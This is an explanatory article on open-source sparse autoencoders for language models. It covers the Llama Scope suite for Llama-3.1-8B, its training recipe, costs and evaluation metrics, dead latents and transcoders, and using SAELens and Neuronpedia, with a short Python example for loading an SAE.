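# Open-source sparse autoencoders: Llama Scope, SAELens and Neuronpedia

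## What a sparse autoencoder is and why people share them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into many parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. People can often say what a part responds to. For example, one SAE for the model Llama-3.1-8B has a part that activates only on text about Brexit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use these parts as their units of study.

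Training SAEs for a whole model takes more computing power than most research groups have, so some groups publish theirs. In October 2024 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Joseph Bloom started SAELens, a software library for training SAEs and loading ones that other people have trained. Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can look up what the parts of a published SAE respond to. Both projects now belong to Decode Research.

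### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector.

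*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and the layers pass information to each other only through it. The numbers the model computes at such a point as it processes a text are the model's activations. A site is the place in a layer where a researcher takes these activations, which can be the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output.

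The individual numbers inside an MLP block are called neurons, and most of them don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, because rare features seldom occur together and interfere. Superposition may not be the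 only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues also built a case without superposition in which a single neuron lowers prediction loss by responding to two unrelated things.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If features are directions, a method that recovers the directions would undo the packing. An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a score for each of its latents, the entries in the SAE's learned set:

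f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, b_enc is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the scores:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and all the columns together form the dictionary. The dictionary is much larger than the vector: Llama Scope's SAEs have 32,768 or 131,072 latents for 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss with two terms:

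L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by the constant λ. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing about it.

Many papers call the latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's suite for its Gemma 2 models, distinguishes the two terms. The distinction is justified because a latent, which SAE training produces, may not match a feature, which the language model supposedly contains.

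### A worked example

Take the activation x = (3, 2, 0) and an SAE with five latents, whose directions are

d1 = (1, 0, 0), d2 = (0, 1, 0), d3 = (0, 0, 1), d4 = (0, −0.6, 0.8), d5 = (0.6, −0.8, 0).

If the encoder's rows are the same five directions and all offsets are zero, its raw scores are 3, 2, 0, −1.2 and 0.2. ReLU sets the −1.2 to zero but keeps the 0.2, although x needs only d1 and d2. This false positive adds an active latent and shifts the reconstruction slightly away from x, to (3.12, 1.84, 0).

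Lowering every encoder offset to −0.5 removes the false positive, but it also shrinks the two correct scores to 2.5 and 1.5. The L1 penalty encourages this shrinkage. With λ = 1, the exact answer (scores of 3 and 2, no error) has a loss of 5, while the shrunken answer has a loss of 4.5 (0.5 from the error and 4 from the penalty). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off, in which plain ReLU either keeps false positives or underestimates the latents that matter.

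Two newer activation functions, TopK and JumpReLU, separate which latents are active from how strongly they activate. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a threshold θ, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

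| Activation | Rule | Latent values | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | ReLU, offsets 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0.2 | 3 | (3.12, 1.84, 0) | 0.04 |
| (3, 2, 0) | ReLU, offsets −0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (3, 2, 0) | TopK, K = 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 2, 0) | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 0 |
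| (3, 2, 1) | TopK, K = 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 1 |
| (3, 2, 1) | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 0 |

The last two rows show the difference between the functions. The activation (3, 2, 1) needs three latents. TopK allows only two for every input, while JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token.

They also differ in training. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because K already fixes the number of active latents, so its loss is just the squared error. JumpReLU's loss adds λ times the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, so gradient descent (the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the loss) has no slope to follow when adjusting θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the slope of the average loss from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed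 activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. An SAE can also be trained with TopK and converted to JumpReLU afterwards, as He and colleagues do.

### What the quality measures miss

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. It doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE, which could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would achieve perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but have no structure.

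Pressure for a low L0 can also cause feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate wherever a more specific latent can take its place. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, describes this problem. A latent for "starts with S" might activate on 95% of the right tokens but miss an arbitrary 5%, and anyone using it as a detector would have no warning.

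Explained variance measures how much of the activation the reconstruction captures. Llama Scope defines it as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², which gives 0.93 for the fifth row of the table. This formula compares the squared error with the vector's squared length rather than with its spread around the average, so it can overstate how good an SAE is. For example, if the average activation has a squared length of 9 and individual activations scatter around it with a mean squared distance of 1, an SAE with no active latents and a b_dec equal to the average would score 0.9. Gemma Scope reports a related measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, which uses "always predict the average" as its baseline. It would show that the same SAE explains none of the variance, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

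Neither of them measures whether the missing part affects the model's predictions. Delta LM loss does, by measuring how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It depends heavily on the site. Lieberum and colleagues found it consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP ones, even though the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same. They conjecture that this is because everything later in the model takes input from the residual stream, while one block's output is only a small addition to it.

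Some papers turn the figure into a percentage, "loss recovered", where 0% corresponds to setting the activations to zero. This makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. If the normal loss is 2 and the zeroed loss is 12, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 scores 98%. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

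A dead latent never or almost never activates, so it wastes capacity. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. A latent activates less easily under TopK than under ReLU, because it must rank among the K largest on an input rather than just exceed zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which all activations share an offset far larger than the differences between them. An SAE with 8,192 latents and K = 64 then uses the same 64 latents on every input, and the other 99.2% are dead.

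Published percentages of dead latents are hard to compare because papers use different thresholds. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. He and colleagues call one inactive after only 100,000, and regard about 10% inactive as satisfactory. A latent for a rare subject could easily be inactive by the second definition without being dead by the first. Both definitions measure only whether a latent activates, and one that does may still be useless.

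There is no agreed standard for evaluating SAEs yet. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 of them and found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. Users choosing between releases would do well to use L0 and delta LM loss to catch gross failures, and to test the SAEs directly on their intended task.

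### Labels written by language models

Llama Scope's dictionaries hold about 21 million latents, far too many for people to read, so researchers automate the labelling. A program collects the texts that activate a latent most strongly and asks a language model to write a short explanation. He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain 768 latents from the 20 strongest contexts for each, and rate how consistent each pattern was from 1 to 5. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that both writes and scores explanations. A common way to score an explanation is to give it to a language model with some new texts and count how often the model correctly predicts which of them activate the latent.

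Labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier method gave the explanation "stop" a good score because it covers every case where the unit activates, even though it also covers many where the unit doesn't. The examples that activate a latent most strongly may not show what it does at lower strength, a limit He and colleagues acknowledge in their own ratings. A latent may also respond to several distinct patterns, and a label written in one pass often captures only one of them, according to *SAGE* (2025).

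Another weakness of the score, according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), is that it measures the latent only through the explanation, so a poor explainer can make a clear latent look obscure. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini writes Neuronpedia's default labels, while stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have written some of the others. A label is best read as a hypothesis to test on new text.

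### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP block turns its input into its output. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes the block's input and is trained to predict the block's output, so its error term is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the prediction.

Transcoders help researchers trace how one latent affects another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) shows that an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one, on the same token, is the product of two factors. The first is the earlier latent's activation, which changes with the text. The second is the match between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction, which is fixed after training. This second factor gives researchers a connection that holds for every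 input. With SAEs, the connection runs through the block's many neurons and changes from one text to the next.

In a blind comparison on a small model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. That difference is not meaningful at this sample size. A transcoder can also predict the MLP's output correctly while computing it differently from the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". If so, a transcoder's dictionary contains fewer new features than its size implies.

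### Where the cost comes from

An SAE's weights are specific to the vector at one site in one layer of one model, so a different layer or model generally needs its own SAE. Llama Scope covers three sites and a transcoder in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, which makes 128 positions. With two dictionary sizes for each position, the total is 256.

Each of these needs activations from a very large amount of text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors for a single-layer model with 512 neurons, and found that more data made the latents sharper. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes of disk. Their whole suite of SAEs used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

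Lieberum and colleagues say they released their SAEs because this cost limits what researchers outside industry can attempt. Zhengfu He and colleagues also want to spare others from training the same SAEs again, and they hope that open suites will become "a common language for researchers to communicate and share insights". A common language requires people to use the same weights, because the numbering of latents is arbitrary in each training run. Latent 4,012 in one SAE does not correspond to latent 4,012 in another, even when both come from the same layer. People who load the same file can refer to a latent by its number and check each other's interpretation of it, and Neuronpedia gives every latent its own page that they can link to.

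## How Llama Scope trained 256 sparse autoencoders on an academic budget

Llama Scope trained one dictionary for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths, for a total of 256, of which 64 are transcoders rather than SAEs in the strict sense. Each file name includes the layer, site and width. R stands for the residual stream after the MLP block, A for the attention output, M for the MLP output and TC for the transcoder. For example, L15R-8x is the residual-stream SAE at layer 15 with eight times as many latents as the activation vector has entries.

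Each latent needs 4,096 encoder weights, 4,096 decoder weights and one encoder offset, and each SAE has another 4,096 decoder offsets. The totals follow:

| Width | Latents per SAE | Parameters per SAE | SAEs | Total latents | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K (8x) | 32,768 | 268 million | 128 | 4.2 million | 34 billion |
| 128K (32x) | 131,072 | 1.07 billion | 128 | 16.8 million | 137 billion |
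| Whole suite | | | 256 | 21 million | 172 billion |

At 2 bytes per parameter, the suite takes up roughly 344 GB, and it has more than 20 times as many parameters as the language model itself. Someone who needs only one site can use a single 32K SAE, which takes up about half a gigabyte.

### The training recipe

Llama Scope sampled its text from SlimPajama, a public corpus of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. It cut each document to 1,024 tokens, ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B, and discarded the activations of the tokens that mark the start and end of a document. Activations from the same document resemble each other, so Llama Scope shuffled the activations before training.

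The typical length of an activation vector differs from site to site, and settings that suit one site could fail at another. He and colleagues therefore multiply every vector at a site by one constant:

S = √4,096 / (average length of x)

For each SAE, Llama Scope rescales the activations by a constant so that their average length is 64. After training, it folds the constant into the SAE's weights and biases, so users can feed in unmodified activations.

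Llama Scope's version of TopK ranks latents by score times the length of the latent's decoder direction. Suppose latent A has a score of 2 and a direction of length 0.5, while latent B has a score of 1.5 and a direction of length 1. A adds a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction and B adds one of length 1.5, so B ranks higher despite its lower score. Standard TopK resets every direction to length 1 after each training step, and SAE training code that does this usually removes part of the gradient too. He and colleagues conjecture that removing it adds noise to the optimiser and slows training.

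K starts at 4,096 and falls to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. When the team fixed K at 50 from the start, many latents in the layer-15 residual-stream SAE did not activate until about a third of the way through training. Both runs ended at the same error, but the one with the falling K reached it sooner. The learning rate climbs to 0.0008 over the first 10,000 steps and drops to zero over the last 20% of training.

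After training, He and colleagues rescale all decoder directions to length 1 and compensate in the encoder. A latent's score then equals the size of its contribution, so they can replace TopK with a single JumpReLU threshold for the whole SAE. They choose the threshold that leaves 50 latents active on average. The switch barely reduces reconstruction quality. Neuronpedia therefore lists the released SAEs as JumpReLU, although the team trained them with TopK.

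### Storing activations or generating them again

The team saved the most through how it handled training data. By He and colleagues' count, a token takes 2 bytes as text, while its activation at one site is 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 8 KB. SAEs are also shallow networks with fast training steps, so a GPU that reads stored activations from disk can easily spend most of its time waiting for data.

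OpenMOSS generated activations during training instead of storing them on disk. The language model fills a buffer in memory with fresh activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. When the SAE has used half the buffer, the language model refills it and the program shuffles it again. With several GPUs, each holds a full copy of the language model, since generating activations is slow but needs little memory. The SAE is split across all the GPUs because training a wide one takes a lot of memory, though it is fast.

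With this method, one A100, a common data-centre GPU, is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the full suite needs 256 training runs. He and colleagues estimate that saving activations in advance would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 MB per second.

The drawback is that the language model has to generate the same activations separately for the 32K and 128K SAEs at each site. Llama Scope estimates that this redundant generation takes one to two times as much computation as generating the activations once. The estimate covers only the repetition between widths. Training one site at a time also means running the model again for each site, even though one pass produces activations for all 32 layers. A group with enough disk space could save those activations and run the model once for the whole suite.

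For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind instead saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly 10,000 times the 2 TB in OpenMOSS's estimate. The project used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

By their figure, storing a site's activations costs 0.1 units if generating them costs 1. Supplying activations to two SAEs then costs 1.1 units with storage and 2 without. For ten SAEs, it costs 1.1 units with storage and 10 without. Llama Scope trained two SAEs per site, so storage would have been cheaper, and OpenMOSS's choice not to store activations makes sense only because the team lacked the disks. Google DeepMind had a stronger reason to store them because it trained SAEs at several levels of sparsity for each site, over 2,000 in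 all, and wanted to be able to retrain any of them at will.

Lieberum and colleagues favour regenerating activations when disk space is strictly limited, when disks are too slow (training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB per second), or when the team knows its training settings in advance. In the last case, the team can train several SAEs at once on a single stream of activations without saving it. A university group that wants a few SAEs with a proven recipe should regenerate activations, while a group that is still searching for a recipe and has fast storage should store them.

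### How much computation it took

"Academic budget" here refers to the equipment, because neither the Llama Scope paper nor its model card gives the number of training tokens or GPU-hours. The best clue to the token count is a later OpenMOSS paper, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, for which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained each of their SAEs for the same language model on 800 million tokens. The 2 TB estimate suggests a similar scale, since 2 TB holds about 244 million activations at 8 KB each.

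If Llama Scope also used 800 million tokens per SAE, training the SAEs would have taken about 0.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the common rule of thumb that a network needs 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. Generating the activations would have taken another 1.5 to 3.3 × 10²¹, depending on whether the program stopped at the layer it needed or ran the whole model. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, the total is roughly 5,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours, or four to seven weeks on a server with eight A100s. A well-equipped university lab could afford this, though many individual researchers could not. It is less than a tenth of Gemma Scope's computation.

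Much of that difference would come from data, since each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on five to twenty times the number of tokens assumed in this estimate.

### Results

He et al. evaluated the suite on 50 million tokens of held-out text. They mainly compared it with plain SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, on the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23. The TopK SAEs cut L0 from around 150 to 50 while explained variance and delta LM loss stayed the same or improved. The 128K SAEs reconstructed activations better than the 32K ones at the same L0.

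Llama Scope's own formula gives an explained variance between about 0.64 and 0.76 at those three layers. Readers can't compare these figures with Gemma Scope's mean-centred ones.

It is unknown whether the recipe beats ordinary TopK. Zhengfu He and colleagues compared the two, and the standard version, which fixes every decoder direction at length 1, scored at least 0.05 lower on explained variance. However, they suspect a bug in their replication and leave the matter to future work. The evidence therefore supports Llama Scope's recipe over plain SAEs, but does not show that ranking latents by decoder length helps.

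In Llama Scope's plots of all 256 SAEs, delta LM loss runs from about 0.05 to above 1 on the residual stream but stays at or below about 0.01 on attention outputs. The wide residual-stream SAE at layer 15, for example, raises the loss by 0.162. The paper's statement that residual-stream SAEs generally do best on L0, explained variance and delta LM loss therefore needs correcting on the last measure, which matters to anyone choosing a site. As in Gemma Scope, the gap probably comes from the site rather than from the quality of the SAEs.

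GPT-4o scored the interpretability of 768 latents, 128 from each of six SAEs. Half of the latents came from plain SAEs trained for comparison, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the TopK latents. The team also reviewed a subset by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. All 768 latents came from 32K residual-stream SAEs at three layers, so these results are weak evidence about most of the suite. The sample included no attention-output or MLP-output SAEs, transcoders or 128K dictionaries.

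Zhengfu He and colleagues used one example to examine what the wider SAEs learn. They picked a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and looked up its nearest neighbours in three SAEs at layer 15. The 128K SAE had a latent for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller SAEs was a general latent for historical movements. They concluded that wide SAEs can learn new features as well as combinations of old ones. A single hand-picked cluster can show that this happens, but it can't show how often wide SAEs learn either kind of feature.

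Because the training texts stopped at 1,024 tokens, the team also tested two layer-15 SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The error had levelled off by that point, so these SAEs remain usable on longer texts, at least at that layer.

### Dead latents in the attention outputs

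Many SAE recipes include an extra loss term to revive dead latents. He and colleagues left it out of Llama Scope's recipe because, they wrote, dead latents were rarely an issue. But on the model card, they mark the 128K attention-output SAEs "Not recommended" because so many of their latents are inactive. These are 32 of the 256 SAEs and contain a fifth of all the latents in the suite. The team writes that they and Johnny Lin had seen the same thing in GPT-2 Small, and that they were not certain of the cause.

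In 2025, Wang and colleagues, including several of Llama Scope's creators, tested the released 32K SAEs. They found that dead latents were concentrated in the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two. Activations in those places also varied along the fewest directions.

Their measure for this is the effective rank. It starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is

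exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the 4,096 dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Much of this reduction comes from the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs. An SAE's latents start in random directions, so at an attention output many of them point partly in directions where the activations barely vary. These latents may rarely score high enough to enter the top K, and so receive no training.

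Wang and colleagues also trained new SAEs at several levels of sparsity. With 32,768 latents, these were the shares that never activated in 10 million tokens:

| Layer and site | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
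| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs do worse in every pairing, but effective rank can't fully explain why. The three residual-stream rows have almost the same rank, yet their share of dead latents at L0 = 32 ranges from 0.3% to 45.7%.

The proposed remedy is to initialise every latent within the subspace that the activations use. The program projects the initial decoder directions onto the 768 directions along which the activations vary most. For the layer-15 attention output, with 32,768 latents and K = 50, this cut the average number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. With a million latents, combining this initialisation with an optimiser suited to sparse updates cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

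The large effect of changing only the starting directions is good evidence that they matter, although Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved. But reviving half the dictionary brought only a small practical gain, lowering delta LM loss from 0.0084 to 0.0078. The released Llama Scope files predate the fix, so users should check how many latents in an attention-output SAE are alive before relying on its nominal width.

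### Llama Scope R1 and Llama Scope 2

OpenMOSS released Llama Scope R1 in February 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page. These SAEs are for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step. Their file paths include training details that the paper on the original suite left out. One set of 32K residual-stream SAEs was trained on 400 million tokens of SlimPajama and 400 million of OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with worked reasoning. Another was trained on 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math alone. This difference matters when comparing latents from the two sets, because an SAE can only learn directions that appear in the model's activations on its training text.

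Llama Scope 2 followed in April 2026. Despite the name, it covers Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Unlike the first suite, it aims to trace a model's computation from input to output. Transcoders make the MLP blocks traceable, but an SAE on an attention block's output shows only what the block produced, not which earlier token the information came from or why the block attended to that token.

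OpenMOSS fills this gap with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention block with thousands of small attention units. In one released version, each layer has about 16,000 units, and 64 are active on each token. The team calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a Complete Replacement Model.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia could draw the resulting graphs, with triangles for Lorsa units and circles for transcoder latents. For each Lorsa unit, the site lists the pairs of latents that contribute most to the link between the two tokens, with one latent at the attending token and the other at the token it attends to. Wang and colleagues found that Lorsa also has dead units, and that a similar change to the starting directions sharply reduces their number.

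OpenMOSS has renamed Language-Model-SAEs, the training library that accompanied the original Llama Scope release, to *Llamascopium*. The library now also trains Lorsa and several other relatives of the SAE. It can convert ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to the SAELens format, and much of its design is based on an early version of SAELens. Anyone reproducing the Llama Scope recipe may want to check the K settings in the documentation's training example, which includes a 10% warm-up for K but sets both the initial and the final K to 50, so K appears to stay constant throughout.

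## Loading, training and publishing with SAELens and Neuronpedia

In February 2024, eight months before Llama Scope, Joseph Bloom published 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for the residual stream at each layer. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) came with the training code, a loader for the weights, and a link to browse the latents on Neuronpedia. The code developed into SAELens, and Neuronpedia shifted its focus from neurons to hosting SAEs.

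Each SAE has about 25,000 latents and took around three hours to train on 300 million tokens. A week earlier, Bloom had trained a single SAE with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, which took 20 hours and cost about $10 on an A6000 graphics card. At that hourly rate, training all 12 new SAEs would cost about $18. GPT-2 Small's prediction loss is 3.3, and it rises to between 3.32 and 3.57 when the output of one SAE replaces the real activations.

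Bloom credited part of the saving to ghost gradients, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the SAE misses. The term is meant to use exp(score), which still changes when a latent's score is negative. Bloom's code instead computed exp(ReLU(score)). ReLU turns every negative score into 0, so the result was always 1 for those scores, and the term could not adjust the encoder weights that kept the latent dead.

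Someone spotted the error within a day of the release. Bloom reran the experiments and found that the SAEs were still good, but that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because the dictionaries were smaller, not for the reason first given. The published weights stayed useful because anyone could measure their loss and L0 directly, but a group that followed the recipe would have reproduced the bug. Public code made the error easy to find, but only people who returned to the post saw the correction.

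### One SAE from start to finish

Llama Scope's 32K residual-stream SAE at layer 4 is one example. Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* page lists its configuration as 32,768 latents, the JumpReLU architecture, a context of 1,024 tokens and the hook `blocks.4.hook_resid_post`. A hook is a named point in the model where a program can read or change activations. This one is the residual stream after layer 4, the fifth layer because numbering starts at zero.

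The code below uses TransformerLens, a library that gives hooks the same names across many models. The model needs about 16 GB of GPU memory, and the SAE adds little.

```python
import torch
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("llama_scope_lxr_8x", "l4r_8x", device="cuda")
model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
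    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)

hook = "blocks.4.hook_resid_post"
tokens = model.to_tokens("The council set aside $40 million for a new bridge.")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=hook)
x = cache[hook][0, 1:].float()        # leaves out the start-of-text token

z = sae.encode(x)                     # one row per token, 32,768 columns
x_hat = sae.decode(z).float()
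l0 = (z > 0).sum(-1)                  # active latents on each token
ev = 1 - ((x - x_hat)**2).sum(-1) / (x**2).sum(-1)
values, indices = z[-1].topk(10)      # strongest latents on the last token
```

L0 should average near 50 over a large sample of ordinary text, though it can be much higher or lower for a single sentence. The `ev` line uses Llama Scope's formula for explained variance, so its results can be compared with the suite's published ones. To judge the SAE, a user should run a few thousand tokens through it and also measure delta LM loss.

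Each number in `indices` corresponds to a latent's page on Neuronpedia. Latent 2022, for example, has the identifier `llama3.1-8b@4-llamascope-res-32k:2022`, and Neuronpedia labels it "numeric values and dollar amounts". If it is among the strongest latents on "$40", that is initial evidence for the label.

Latent 2446 is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "proper nouns and specific entities", a category broad enough to cover much of the text in a newspaper. Its Neuronpedia page also lists the ten next tokens that the latent's direction most directly promotes, led by "shell" and "game", but their values range only from 0.15 down to 0.13, so no token stands out. Such a list also leaves out what the 27 later layers do with the direction, which makes it a weak guide this early in a model.

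The latent activates on 0.050% of tokens, about a third of the average rate for this SAE. With an L0 of 50, the average latent activates on 50/32,768 of tokens, or about 0.15%.

### How mistakes show up

Every residual-stream, attention-output and MLP-output vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so an SAE attached to the wrong layer or site runs without an error and returns plausible-looking latents. Its reconstruction is usually poor, but neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so an SAE that is off by one layer may reconstruct only slightly worse. Running the SAE on the layers either side is a quick check, since reconstruction should be best at the right layer.

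Layer numbering also differs between releases. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream before the numbered layer (`hook_resid_pre`), while Llama Scope's read it after, so "layer 4" means a different depth in each. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so the output of layer 4 is at index 5.

Loading the wrong model variant is harder to catch. He and colleagues found no significant worsening of L0 or delta LM loss when they ran their residual-stream SAEs on the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, except at the last layer. Good values on these metrics therefore don't prove that the user loaded the intended model. Written descriptions can be wrong. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page covers SAEs for a 4-billion-parameter chat model, but an example on it describes them as trained on a 270-million-parameter base model. The model and hook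 names in an SAE's metadata are a better place to check.

Scaling the activations wrongly changes L0, the number of active latents. If a user doubles the activations, the encoder's products double too, but the offsets and JumpReLU threshold stay the same, so more latents exceed the threshold. Halving the activations has the opposite effect. Llama Scope's SAEs take unmodified activations, so users should not normalise the input. TransformerLens can cause a related problem, because its default loader alters a model's weights to simplify analysis. SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends `from_pretrained_no_processing` because most SAEs were trained on unaltered activations.

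Special tokens distort averages such as mean L0. In many language models, the first token's activation vector is far longer than the others, and Llama Scope's SAEs were not trained on it. If ten ordinary tokens have 50 active latents each and the start token has 2,000, the average L0 is 227. Printing L0 for each token reveals the cause.

### SAELens version 6

Decode Research released version 6 of SAELens on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. For most users the main change was to `from_pretrained`, which used to return the SAE, its configuration and a table of how often each latent activates. It now returns only the SAE. Old code still runs but gives a warning. Google's page for Gemma Scope 2 still shows the old form.

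The function accepts either a name from SAELens's list of known releases or any Hugging Face repository that holds SAEs in SAELens format. For other formats, a user can write a custom loader, which is short code that translates another library's file into SAELens's names and settings. The developers ask people to contribute good loaders to SAELens.

A loaded SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module, so TransformerLens is optional. Users can collect activations with Transformers or nnsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internals, and pass them to `encode`. SAELens also has a newer bridge for models that the older TransformerLens interface doesn't support, such as Gemma 3. The bridge was still in beta when the developers wrote the guide.

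SAELens can also put an SAE inside the running model, which lets a researcher set one latent to zero and see how the predictions change. By default, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes the predictions. Setting `use_error_term` adds the error back, so the predictions stay the same until the researcher edits a latent.

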